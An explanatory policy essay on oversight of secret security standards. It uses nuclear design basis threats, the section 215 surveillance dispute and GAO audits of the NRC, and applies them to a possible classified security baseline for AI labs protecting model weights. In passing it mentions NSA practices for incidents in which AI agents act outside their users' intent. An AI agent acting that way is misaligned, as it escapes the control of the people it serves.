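# How security standards that the public cannot inspect are held to account

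## What is a secret security standard, and what would the public need to know about it?

A secret security standard, or secret baseline, is a minimum level of protection that a government sets for something dangerous or valuable without making the decisive part of the text public. The United States has long used such standards at nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons sites and in commercial aviation. In each case, the reason for secrecy is that an attacker who could read the standard would learn what the defenders expect and could plan for something else.

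People who live near a reactor or board an aircraft therefore depend on a rule that they cannot read, whereas most safety rules are public. Semafor, discussing the US government's unpublished tests of AI models, pointed out that medicines and cars have no secret approval methods, and argued that secrecy does little for public confidence. That is a fair point about confidence, but it leaves out the reason for the secrecy. Attackers who know how many intruders a plant's guards can defeat can bring more, whereas publishing a crash test does not change what happens in a crash.

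The public can instead hope for assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, held by someone who cannot see the evidence. That assurance has to come through cleared overseers and declassified summaries. Cleared overseers are people or bodies outside the standard-setting agency who have authority to read the classified material. Declassified summaries are public versions of secret documents with the protected details removed.

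### The design basis threat

The clearest example of a secret standard is the design basis threat (DBT), the official description of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the DBT covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, writes the DBT for civilian reactors.

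A DBT describes an attacker rather than listing the fences and locks a plant must have. The NRC writes the description, the plant's operator designs a defence that should beat that attacker, and the NRC then stages a mock attack, known as a force-on-force test, to see whether the defence works. The defence and the test both depend on the description, so if the NRC assumes too few attackers, a plant can meet every later requirement and still be defeated by a slightly larger group.

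Part of the standard is public. The regulation that the NRC published in March 2007 requires plants to prepare for cyber attacks, bombs carried on boats, and attackers who are willing to die. The number of attackers, their weapons, and the size of the bomb are secret, although these details determine whether a plant's preparation is strong or weak.

The standard also limits what a private plant must defend against. A rule dating from 1967, when officials were worried about Cuba, exempts plants from having to defeat an "enemy of the state". The 2007 regulation clarified that this means attacks of a kind that typically only a foreign military could carry out, which remain the government's responsibility.

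### Who may read what

Information is classified when an authorised official judges that its release would damage national security. Presidents set the system by executive order, and it has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage". With narrow exceptions, only information that the government owns, produces or controls can be classified. A security plan that a company's staff write for its own buildings is therefore not normally classified, even if it would be useful to an intruder.

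Private companies run most American reactors, so nuclear regulators needed a way early on to protect security details that were not classified. Congress created a separate category for these details, called Safeguards Information. Anyone who holds it must protect it or face civil and criminal penalties. People need a background check and a work-related reason to see it, but not a security clearance. Aviation has a similar category, Sensitive Security Information, which includes airport security programmes and screening procedures.

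Company secrets fall under yet another body of law. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner decides who sees it, and federal officials who receive it in their work can be prosecuted for passing it on without authority. An AI lab's network layout, known weaknesses and internal security test results would mostly count as trade secrets.

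A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to read classified information up to a certain level. To read a particular file, the person must also have a need-to-know, which means that whoever holds the information accepts that the person requires it for official work. The holder is often the agency that wrote the standard, so an agency can have a say in who scrutinises it.

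A Top Secret clearance does not give its holder a right to see a company's trade secrets. To fully check a classified security baseline for AI labs, someone would need access to intelligence about the attackers, the text of the requirements, and the labs' own compliance records. Someone who had read only the requirements could judge how demanding they are, but not whether any lab followed them.

### Five claims

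An official who tells the public that a secret baseline is sound is making five separate claims:

1. The baseline exists and binds. Organisations have to meet it and cannot treat it as advice.
2. It is adequate. Meeting it would stop the attackers it ought to stop.
3. It is current. Officials revise it when the attackers change, or when the thing they are protecting does.
4. Officials enforce it. They test the organisations against it and make them correct failures.
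5. Its authors worked from evidence about attackers, and did not trim it to suit the companies they regulate.

People can easily mistake evidence that a standard is enforced for evidence that it is adequate, and they are most likely to do so with mock attacks. In a force-on-force test, the mock attackers stay within the numbers and weapons that the design basis threat (DBT) allows. If the guards win, the plant has met the standard. That is good evidence of enforcement but no evidence that the standard is adequate, because nobody in the exercise tried a larger force.

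A standard can also be demanding but rarely checked. The NRC raised its threat standard in 2003, but GAO reported that the agency had run its new tests at only about a third of plants by November 2005. A plant can also comply fully with a standard that is no longer adequate. The 2003 revision was a response to the attacks of September 2001, and between the two, a plant that fully met the older standard was guarding against a threat that the NRC was about to redefine.

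The claim about evidence matters because it is hard to observe whether a standard is adequate. Serious attacks on guarded sites are rare, so ten years without one are consistent with a strong standard or with a weak one that nobody has tested. Ten years without a known theft would be even weaker evidence at an AI lab, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never find out. Where results cannot settle whether a standard is good enough, an overseer has to look at how its authors arrived at it, even though a careful analysis could still be wrong and a standard based entirely on lobbying could be strong enough by luck.

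### What a baseline for AI labs would protect

The most obvious thing to protect is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. Secret training data, methods and algorithmic insights also matter because they would help a rival build an equivalent. So do chips, software and data centres, where an intruder might sabotage or quietly alter a model without stealing anything. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks, has a similar view of what to protect. It lists training data, models, abilities and lifecycles in its description of its *Super Intelligence Security Center* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI).

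Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list of ways to break into a lab from RAND, a US policy research institute. Its nine categories range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. A model's abilities can also be copied without a break-in. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by sending them millions of requests and training on the answers, a technique called distillation. A lab could comply fully with a baseline for buildings and internal networks and still lose a good deal this way.

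RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo co-wrote, provides the usual scale for measuring a lab's defences. The scale is public but not binding. Like a DBT, it is defined by the attackers that the defences should stop. A lab at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is enough to stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 is enough to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, most of which are part of governments. SL5 should withstand those same organisations even when the target is one of their top priorities.

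A lab could pass every inspection at SL2 and still lose its weights to one bribed employee, because SL2 does not cover insiders. At the top of the scale, the problem is feasibility. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models while defending them against a high-priority operation by the most capable states, and estimated that building such data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. If that is right, no lab could yet meet a baseline set at SL5, but a lower baseline would concede that the strongest attackers might succeed. The NRC could avoid a similar problem by leaving defence against foreign armies to the armed forces. Exempting AI labs from defending against foreign states would defeat most of the purpose of a baseline, because those states are the main reason for wanting one.

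Nevo also explains that companies are unlikely to reach the right level of security on their own, because they bear only a fraction of the harm that a theft would cause, and a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not will fall behind them. Companies would have the same reasons to argue for a weak baseline while officials were drafting one.

### The legal position in December 2026

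No binding classified security baseline for AI labs is publicly known. The nearest thing in federal statute is a provision about guidance in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA's director to develop security guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the points in its supply chain and development where access would help such an adversary, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. The director publishes the guidance "at unclassified or classified levels", for whichever agencies, research bodies and companies the director considers appropriate.

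Section 6601 places duties only on the NSA, and it contains no inspections, penalties or deadline. Companies that help develop the guidance do so voluntarily. The director "shall publish" the guidance but only "may update" it, so keeping it current is optional. An AI company that received the guidance and ignored all of it would not breach the section. An agency could later make the same content binding by writing it into a contract or regulation.

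Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the guidance exists yet. The announcements that the NSA listed between 8 September and 4 November 2026 include nothing that it presents as its response to section 6601, though the agency has published on related topics. In March 2026 it issued guidance on risks in the AI supply chain, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarises, and its September advisory on distillation deals with one form of theft. In October NSA (2026) and partner agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt these practices, which address loss of control over models rather than spying. A classified document would not appear in a public list of announcements, so the NSA could already have given one to a few cleared employees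 at the labs without leaving any sign in the public record.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders guidance on "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". It defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, which excludes private labs. For them, it provides for partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include shared threat intelligence, joint mock attacks and help with vetting staff. However, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which include rigorous security measures for the AI that the government adopts. This could bind labs that sell to the government, but only for the systems they sell. Executive Order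 14409, on government review of new models before release, also relies heavily on voluntary cooperation, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) noted.

Later commitments have not changed this. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump that includes stronger internal security controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Stan also reports that the task force set up to follow the accord discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that the companies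 will write their own standards through an industry body, with voluntary guidance from the government.

On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington to stop treating lab security as a private business decision, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. A week later, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs secure and police themselves. VandeHei also likened the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. But that scrutiny concerns the models and their release, so a lab could satisfy it while guarding its weights badly.

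NSPM-11 provided for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The memorandum gives no other detail about what the annex covers, so a reader without a clearance cannot check whether it includes lab security.

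## What can cleared congressional committees learn, and what can they say?

Congressional committees have more power over a secret baseline than any other cleared overseer. They can question the officials who wrote it, change the law behind it and cut its budget. But members learn most of what they know about it in closed sessions, and they can tell their constituents little of what they hear there.

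### How a committee gets to see a secret standard

Each committee covers particular agencies, so the agency that writes a standard largely determines which committees can examine it. The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee, which covers the spy agencies. The armed services committees cover the military, nuclear weapons sites and, along with the intelligence committees, the NSA. In the House, Energy and Commerce covers the NRC and Homeland Security covers airport screening, while the Senate divides these subjects differently. Oversight of a baseline for AI labs could easily be split between committees. If the NSA wrote it and the Commerce Department inspected the labs, the intelligence committees would have the best claim to see the text, while the commerce committees would have a stronger claim to the inspection results.

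Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance because they are elected, though House members must first swear an oath of secrecy. Their aides, who do most of the detailed reading, need clearances. Neither group has an automatic right to a particular file, because agencies still apply the need-to-know test. Committee leaders often have to bargain over who may attend a briefing.

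An inquiry usually starts with a request from the committee's chair. Officials brief members or aides in a secure room, where any notes normally stay. The committee may then question officials at a closed hearing. If an agency refuses to cooperate, the committee can vote to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Enforcing one against the executive branch can take years in court, so both sides usually negotiate. Subpoenas may work better against companies. An AI lab could not withhold its security test results merely because they were trade secrets, so a committee could in principle gather all the evidence needed to check a baseline.

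For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president notify only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Congress has considered similar limits on access to details of security measures. The House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) provided for a secret list of sites where the CIA could disable drones. It limited the transportation committees' access to four members, the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, each of whom could choose one cleared aide. A group that small would struggle to check anything technical.

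Even the intelligence committees face obstacles. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), members complained that the separation between the most restricted military and intelligence programmes impedes their oversight. They also wrote that agencies had historically not given them timely notice when declassifying information about intelligence sources and methods.

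### Secret instructions and public levers

Congress also writes secret documents. Each year the intelligence committees draft an authorization bill, which approves the spy agencies' spending and orders reports from them. Most of the spending details go into a classified annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained that the annex's spending schedule has the legal status of public law, and that any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules. Committee reports can also contain instructions. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for the previous year, the negotiators told the executive branch to comply with all the direction in the Senate committee's report. Members could use an annex to require monthly NSA reports on lab security without the public knowing.

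These instructions have force because an agency that ignores them may get a smaller budget the next year. The Senate can also question nominees for senior posts and refuse to confirm them. In a dissent attached to the 2026 report, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected that the new bill would give up some of this power by ending Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and at the office that coordinates the spy agencies. He noted that these lawyers advise on secret activities, which makes a public hearing before their appointment more valuable.

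### The secret reading of section 215

The best-known test of what members can say about a secret rule concerns surveillance. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 2001, widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism. Section 215 of the act let the FBI ask a special court for business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that the phone records of millions of Americans were relevant as a whole, because investigators could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court secretly agreed, and the NSA then collected records of who called whom, when and for how long.

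Section 215 of the Patriot Act was public, but few people could read the court's interpretation of it. The intelligence committees had received a secret report on the surveillance powers on 2 February 2011, according to an amendment quoted in emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011). Their members had also seen classified legal opinions on the Patriot Act that most of their colleagues had not, according to emptywheel's *The Government's Patriotic Databases on Innocent Americans* (2011).

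In May 2011 the Senate was about to extend the provision for four years. Two Democrats on its intelligence committee, Wyden and Mark Udall of Colorado, believed their colleagues did not understand what they were voting for. Wyden warned that when Americans found out how the government had interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", and added that many members of Congress had no idea what the interpretation was (*Statement of Senator Wyden On Patriot Act Reauthorization*, 2011). He also asked Udall how senators could hold a thoughtful debate about a law whose meaning was secret (*PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011*, Congressional Record, 2011).

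The two senators and two colleagues proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the official interpretation (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law*, 2011). They never got a vote on it. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that the Senate moved towards passing the extension without letting them offer the amendment. They tried again in a 2012 letter to the attorney general, which PolitiFact reproduced, describing a "significant gap" between what most Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it did. They still could not reveal the specifics of what they had learned, as The Nation's *The Patriot Act You Don’t Know About* pointed out.

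The restriction applied even when an official misled the public in front of them. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it without disclosing the programme.

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that exposed it. By the end of July, Udall had called on the Senate floor for an end to the "bulk phone records collection program" (Congressional Record, 2013). He had argued in 2011 that the law lacked safeguards, but now he could name the programme he meant. Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) argued that the public's reaction had largely proved the two senators right, and that people should take their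 later hints seriously.

Wyden and Udall sat on the right committee, had access to the classified documents and strongly wanted to tell the public about the problem. Yet for two years, citizens could learn from them only that some power in a long statute was wider than it looked. A senator who thought that a secret baseline for AI labs was too weak would face the same difficulty. It might be too specific to say in public even that the standard would not stop a foreign intelligence service, and nobody could learn what needed fixing from a senator who said only that they had concerns.

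If no senator complains, the public learns even less. The members may be satisfied, none of them may have looked, or the critics may have lost an argument behind closed doors. Wyden lost such an argument in May 2026, when he tried to amend the classified annex because of intelligence activities that he found troubling. The chairman ruled that his two amendments had missed the committee's deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden, who had filed them five days before the meeting, wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee he could not recall it refusing to consider an annex amendment. He and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico voted against the whole bill partly for this reason. Their dissent in the Senate Intelligence Committee report does not identify the activities.

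An important difference between the section 215 case and a security baseline is that the number of attackers in a DBT is much closer to an intelligence technique than to a law. The senators were objecting to secret law, and their 2011 amendment accepted that the government may properly keep particular intelligence techniques secret. On their principle, officials could withhold the number of attackers but should publish the fact that a baseline exists, which organisations it binds and what happens to those that fail to meet it. The NRC's 2007 regulation roughly meets this test, but a binding baseline whose existence was classified would not.

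### What members can do without telling the public

Defenders of the committees can reply that members can fix a problem without telling the public about it. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write a new design basis threat through a public rulemaking, and to stage mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. Nobody had to publish the number of attackers. Members can also withhold money from a programme until its managers change it, and threatening to do so in a closed session may be enough.

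This is a good argument about security but a much weaker one about assurance, because citizens cannot tell whether a committee quietly fixed a weak baseline or ignored it. The argument also assumes that a majority agrees with the critics, but most members of the Senate committee who knew about the phone records programme supported it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but only after the leak let voters and other members join the debate.

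The Senate intelligence committee can also vote to release classified information that it believes the public should know, under the 1976 resolution that created it. If the president objects within five days, the full Senate decides. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The vote split along party lines and President Trump favoured the release, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a committee wanted to embarrass a president who objected.

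A single member can also disclose secret information in Congress without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The member's own chamber can still punish such a disclosure, for example by removing the member from a committee. Members have a better reason for restraint with a security baseline, because explaining exactly why the labs' defences were too weak would show foreign spies how to get in.

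Members can more safely give a general verdict, and its value depends on who gives it. If a senator who has often criticised the spy agencies read a baseline and called it strong, that would be some evidence that it is, because they would probably have objected to a weak one. The public would learn little from the praise of a member who has never dissented.

Britain has a more regular way of publishing such verdicts. The prime minister nominates members of both houses of Parliament to the Intelligence and Security Committee, and Parliament appoints them. They read classified material and write reports for publication. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages after consulting the committee, and asterisks usually mark the cuts, so readers can see where something is missing. But ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and it doesn't control the agencies' budgets.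 The prime minister's role can also cause delay. The committee's report on Russia appeared in July 2020, nine months after the prime minister received it, with a general election in between.

### How Shays held a public hearing on a secret standard

Members of Congress have sometimes managed to discuss a secret standard openly and in detail. Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, chaired a House subcommittee that could investigate a wide range of national security programmes. He commissioned GAO's 2006 report on nuclear plants, whose public version described how the NRC had dropped some weapons from its draft DBT after the industry objected. He then held an open hearing on whether the NRC had strengthened its standards since 2001.

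One witness, Danielle Brian, led the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that wanted tougher standards. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, she quoted GAO's findings page by page and accused the NRC of basing its standard on what the industry was willing to pay for. GAO had already produced a version of its findings that was safe to publish, so members could put them to the NRC without revealing anything secret, while Wyden and Udall had no comparable document.

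The subject was also easier to discuss, because the complaint was that companies had too much influence over the standard, and GAO could describe their lobbying without naming the weapons. With section 215, the problem was itself secret, so no one could describe it without revealing the secret. Members can therefore more easily debate in public whether a baseline was based on the evidence than whether it is strong enough.

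The hearing reached this limit when the discussion turned to particular weapons. GAO had described one of them only as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. Brian told the subcommittee that POGO, an advocacy group, believed it was the rocket-propelled grenade. A member who had read the classified list could neither confirm nor correct that guess, so listeners had to decide how far to trust it.

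### Why committees seldom look

Shays's close interest was unusual. Political scientists have long tried to explain why members spend so little time on oversight. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee looks for problems by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to catch an agency's mistakes, then waits for them to complain.

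McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Patrols spend time on programmes that may be working well, and voters rarely notice them. When a group raises an alarm, members know somebody cares about the problem, and they can take credit for solving it. Low attendance at routine hearings therefore does not prove that Congress has lost control of an agency.

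Their argument depends on outsiders being able to see what the agency does. People who live near a reactor would benefit from a stricter DBT, but they cannot complain that it allows for too few attackers if they do not know the number. A regulated company, however, has to know enough of the standard to comply with it, and it will object if the requirements are expensive. A committee that waited for complaints about a classified AI baseline would therefore hear mostly from labs that found it too strict. Guards, engineers and other insiders could correct this imbalance only if they had a safe way to report what they knew.

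If outside groups cannot alert Congress to problems, committees have to look for problems themselves. Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) explains why they do this badly in intelligence. Members need years to learn a technical and secretive subject, but the House limits how long most of them can serve on its intelligence committee. The work also wins few votes, because intelligence has few organised interest groups and a member who spends months improving a secret programme cannot tell voters about it. Zegart also argues that the committees have weak control over money, because separate appropriations committees make the final spending decisions. Congress created many of these weaknesses and could remove them.

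Wyden is a partial counterexample, because the Senate dropped its own term limit in 2004 and he has had time to become an expert. But the 2011 and 2026 disputes suggest that expertise is not enough when the majority disagrees. A baseline for AI labs would probably attract more political interest than most intelligence programmes, since AI companies are prominent and many voters worry about their products. Several senators wrote letters in 2026 about the government's framework for reviewing AI models. Members would therefore have more reason to ask questions, but they would still need the baseline's text and the inspection results to judge the answers.

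### What Congress has asked to hear about AI lab security

Congress can make patrols easier by requiring agencies to report on a schedule, so that members do not have to know what to ask for. House members proposed this for AI security in June 2025. Their bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025), would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for protecting advanced AI from theft, and to send the intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* described a Senate version from Todd Young and Mark Kelly, who both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

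The House intelligence bill from later in 2025 included the same playbook and required reports after 180 days and one year. Congress enacted section 6601 instead, and the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires no report to any committee.

| | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (proposed June 2025) | Section 6601 (enacted December 2025) |
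|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days, to the two intelligence committees | None |
| Public version | Required for the final report | Not required |
| Classified material | Optional annex | The NSA may issue the guidance at classified levels |
| Government's role in securing labs | The NSA must identify security levels that would need substantial government involvement | Not covered |
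| Security duties for labs | None | None |

The proposed reports would have helped members judge the quality of the NSA's advice. The agency would have had to analyse a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how it would protect model weights and vet staff. The committees could then have compared the labs' own practices with this demanding example. Independent experts could have criticised the public version, which would have restored a form of "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert Congress to problems.

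Even so, the bill would have given Congress much less information about the labs themselves. It did not require the NSA to report whether any company followed the playbook, and it said the passage on government involvement was not to be read as authorizing regulation or enforcement. It also exempted the NSA's consultations with AI developers from the law on federal advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings, so outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether companies had persuaded the agency to weaken its advice. The committees can still ask the NSA for its section 6601 guidance, but they have to take the initiative, and because the agency has no deadline, it may have nothing to show them.

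The intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027 contain more about AI, but little that would fill this gap. The Senate bill, S. 4615, would have the NSA run a three-year pilot programme to share threat intelligence with AI developers that serve the military or the spy agencies. The current text bars the programme from setting standards and requires only one report to Congress, due 90 days before the programme ends. Another section would require a report within 90 days on whether the government's process for handling newly found software flaws is adequate for weaknesses in AI systems, including ones that allow model theft.

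Other sections of the Senate bill would require the spy agencies to produce a classified report every 180 days on their own new uses of AI, and to assess the risks before the government licenses exports of American model weights. None of the bill's AI provisions would require a report on whether private labs meet a security standard. In the accompanying report, however, the Senate Intelligence Committee favoured faster clearances or one-time access to secrets for leading AI companies and researchers. This could help labs defend themselves, and would let more people outside government spot a bad classified standard.

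The House committee approved its own version in a closed meeting on 20 July 2026, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, accepted in a statement (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) that the secrecy of intelligence work gives members a "heightened responsibility" to oversee it rigorously. According to the committee's summary, the bill would enlarge the role of the NSA's AI Security Center and increase sharing of information about AI threats and safety, but the summary lists no report on how well the labs protect their models. Either committee could have put such a requirement in its classified annex, which only cleared readers can see.

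## What can the Government Accountability Office establish from classified files?

Few members of Congress have time to compare successive drafts of a security standard or check them against the intelligence behind them, but they can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to do it. GAO is part of the legislative branch, so its auditors do not answer to the president or to the agencies they audit. Its reviews of nuclear security show how much outside auditors with access can learn about a secret standard, and how much of that they can publish.

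### How a classified review works

GAO conducts reviews when congressional committees request them or when a law or committee report requires them, according to *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, GAO's page on its current leadership. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can also start a review but seldom does.

Federal law entitles GAO to see the records of the agencies it audits. Its staff need clearances to read classified files and must protect those files as strictly as the agency does. If an agency refuses to hand over a record, GAO can sue for it unless the record concerns activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

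The agency comments on GAO's draft report and identifies any details it thinks must stay secret. GAO can keep a criticism that the agency disputes, but it has no power to declassify another agency's information, so it cannot publish a number that the agency insists is classified. It may therefore write a classified report for cleared readers and a public one without the protected details. The head of the agency then has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency is doing about the recommendations, and GAO tracks progress on its website.

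### Limits at the intelligence agencies

GAO has much less access to the spy agencies, which long argued that only the intelligence committees should oversee them. Gene Dodaro, who led GAO until the end of 2025, told Congress that the agencies' resistance "has greatly impeded GAO's work" for those same committees. The lawyer Kel McClanahan, who quoted Dodaro in later testimony to House appropriators, explained that Congress compromised in 2010 by agreeing that the rules needed clarifying but leaving the job to the executive branch. Under the US Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021), the director of national intelligence, who leads the agencies GAO would audit, writes the directive that governs GAO's access after consulting the comptroller general.

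The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the director's office (ODNI). It commits the agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. But under the directive, agencies should generally withhold information from GAO reviews of core intelligence work, such as spying operations, analysis and counterintelligence.

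GAO benefited somewhat from this arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) described a revived role for GAO in intelligence oversight and pointed to a Senate hearing on the agencies' use of contractors. However, contracting is a management subject, very different from the agencies' assessments of foreign attackers. The directive was still in force in 2026, although ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carried a notice that officials were reviewing all such policies.

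### Comparing drafts of the nuclear standard

GAO could look much more closely at the work of the NRC, which is not an intelligence agency. For the 2006 report that Christopher Shays commissioned, auditors spent from November 2004 to January 2006 examining how the NRC had arrived at the tougher design basis threat (DBT) it issued in April 2003.

GAO compared four versions of the standard: the old DBT, as described in a February 2000 staff paper; the draft the NRC sent to outsiders in January 2003; the version its staff recommended to the commissioners that April; and the version the commissioners approved. The auditors then checked the changes against written comments on the January draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. They also read the commissioners' votes and the staff's reports on terrorism, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had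 taken part.

Even here the auditors' access was incomplete, because the NRC had blacked out passages containing other agencies' classified information. The auditors chose the passages they wanted to read, and the NRC asked the agencies for permission, which all but one gave.

| Part of the DBT | NEI's objection to the January draft | Staff recommendation in April | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
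| Number of attackers | GAO reports none | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Too large; some sites lacked room to keep it far enough away | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Several removed, but at least one kept despite NEI's objection | Two more removed |
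| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the risk by screening and monitoring staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | GAO reports none | A limit that reflected attackers' need for speed | Reduced |

The vehicle bomb is the clearest case of the industry getting what it asked for. The staff explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the January draft. The staff may well have been right, since officials at both the NRC and the Energy Department told GAO that most terrorist vehicle bombs were smaller than even the one in the final standard.

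The decisions on weapons are harder to justify. NEI estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year, and warned that another would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. The staff dropped several weapons but kept one that they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, although the staff had strong evidence for including both. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

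In their summary of the decision, the commissioners gave no reason for removing the two weapons. In the written votes, one commissioner classed them as weapons of an enemy of the United States, and plants do not have to defeat such enemies. Another accepted that terrorists had become more likely to use them, but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them.

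GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well-defined", but concluded that it had created the appearance of industry influence. GAO also noted that the staff had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis. Both statements could be true, because analysts can reach a new conclusion from the same intelligence. Auditors can compare drafts to establish when a text changed and whose suggestion the change matched, but they cannot prove why the staff made the change. The industry did not always get what it wanted, since the staff kept the violent insider threat even though NEI put the cost at up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra personnel.

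The NRC had good reasons to consult the companies, which knew things its analysts did not, such as how much land each site had for barriers. GAO accepted this and agreed that commissioners could decide what was reasonable to ask of private guards. It objected to having the same analysts assess the threat and hear complaints about the cost. If analysts allow for what plants can afford without saying so, the commissioners will think they are reading an estimate of what terrorists can do.

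GAO therefore recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments. It also asked the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for deciding which threats were too much for private guards, including how to weigh each factor. A third recommendation concerned the mock attacks.

The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said it had deliberately analysed the threat and consulted companies at the same time to move quickly after September 2001, and had since returned to analysing the threat first. It resisted detailed criteria, arguing that they could unduly restrict the commissioners and that the commissioners' reasons were already in the voting record. GAO had read that record and replied that individual commissioners had used different criteria.

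### What only the classified version held

At the NRC's request, GAO removed Safeguards Information, the protected category for nuclear security details, before publishing. GAO wrote that the public version was otherwise substantially the same as the classified one, which contained additional details about the design basis threat (DBT) and plant security. The public version shows that the number of attackers in the DBT rose, that the staff reduced the size of the bomb, and that the commissioners removed two weapons. It omits the new number of attackers, how much smaller the bomb became, and which weapons were removed.

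The public thus has a detailed account of how the NRC wrote the standard but knows very little about what it contains. When an official claims that a secret standard rests on evidence rather than lobbying, auditors can test that claim and publish most of the results.

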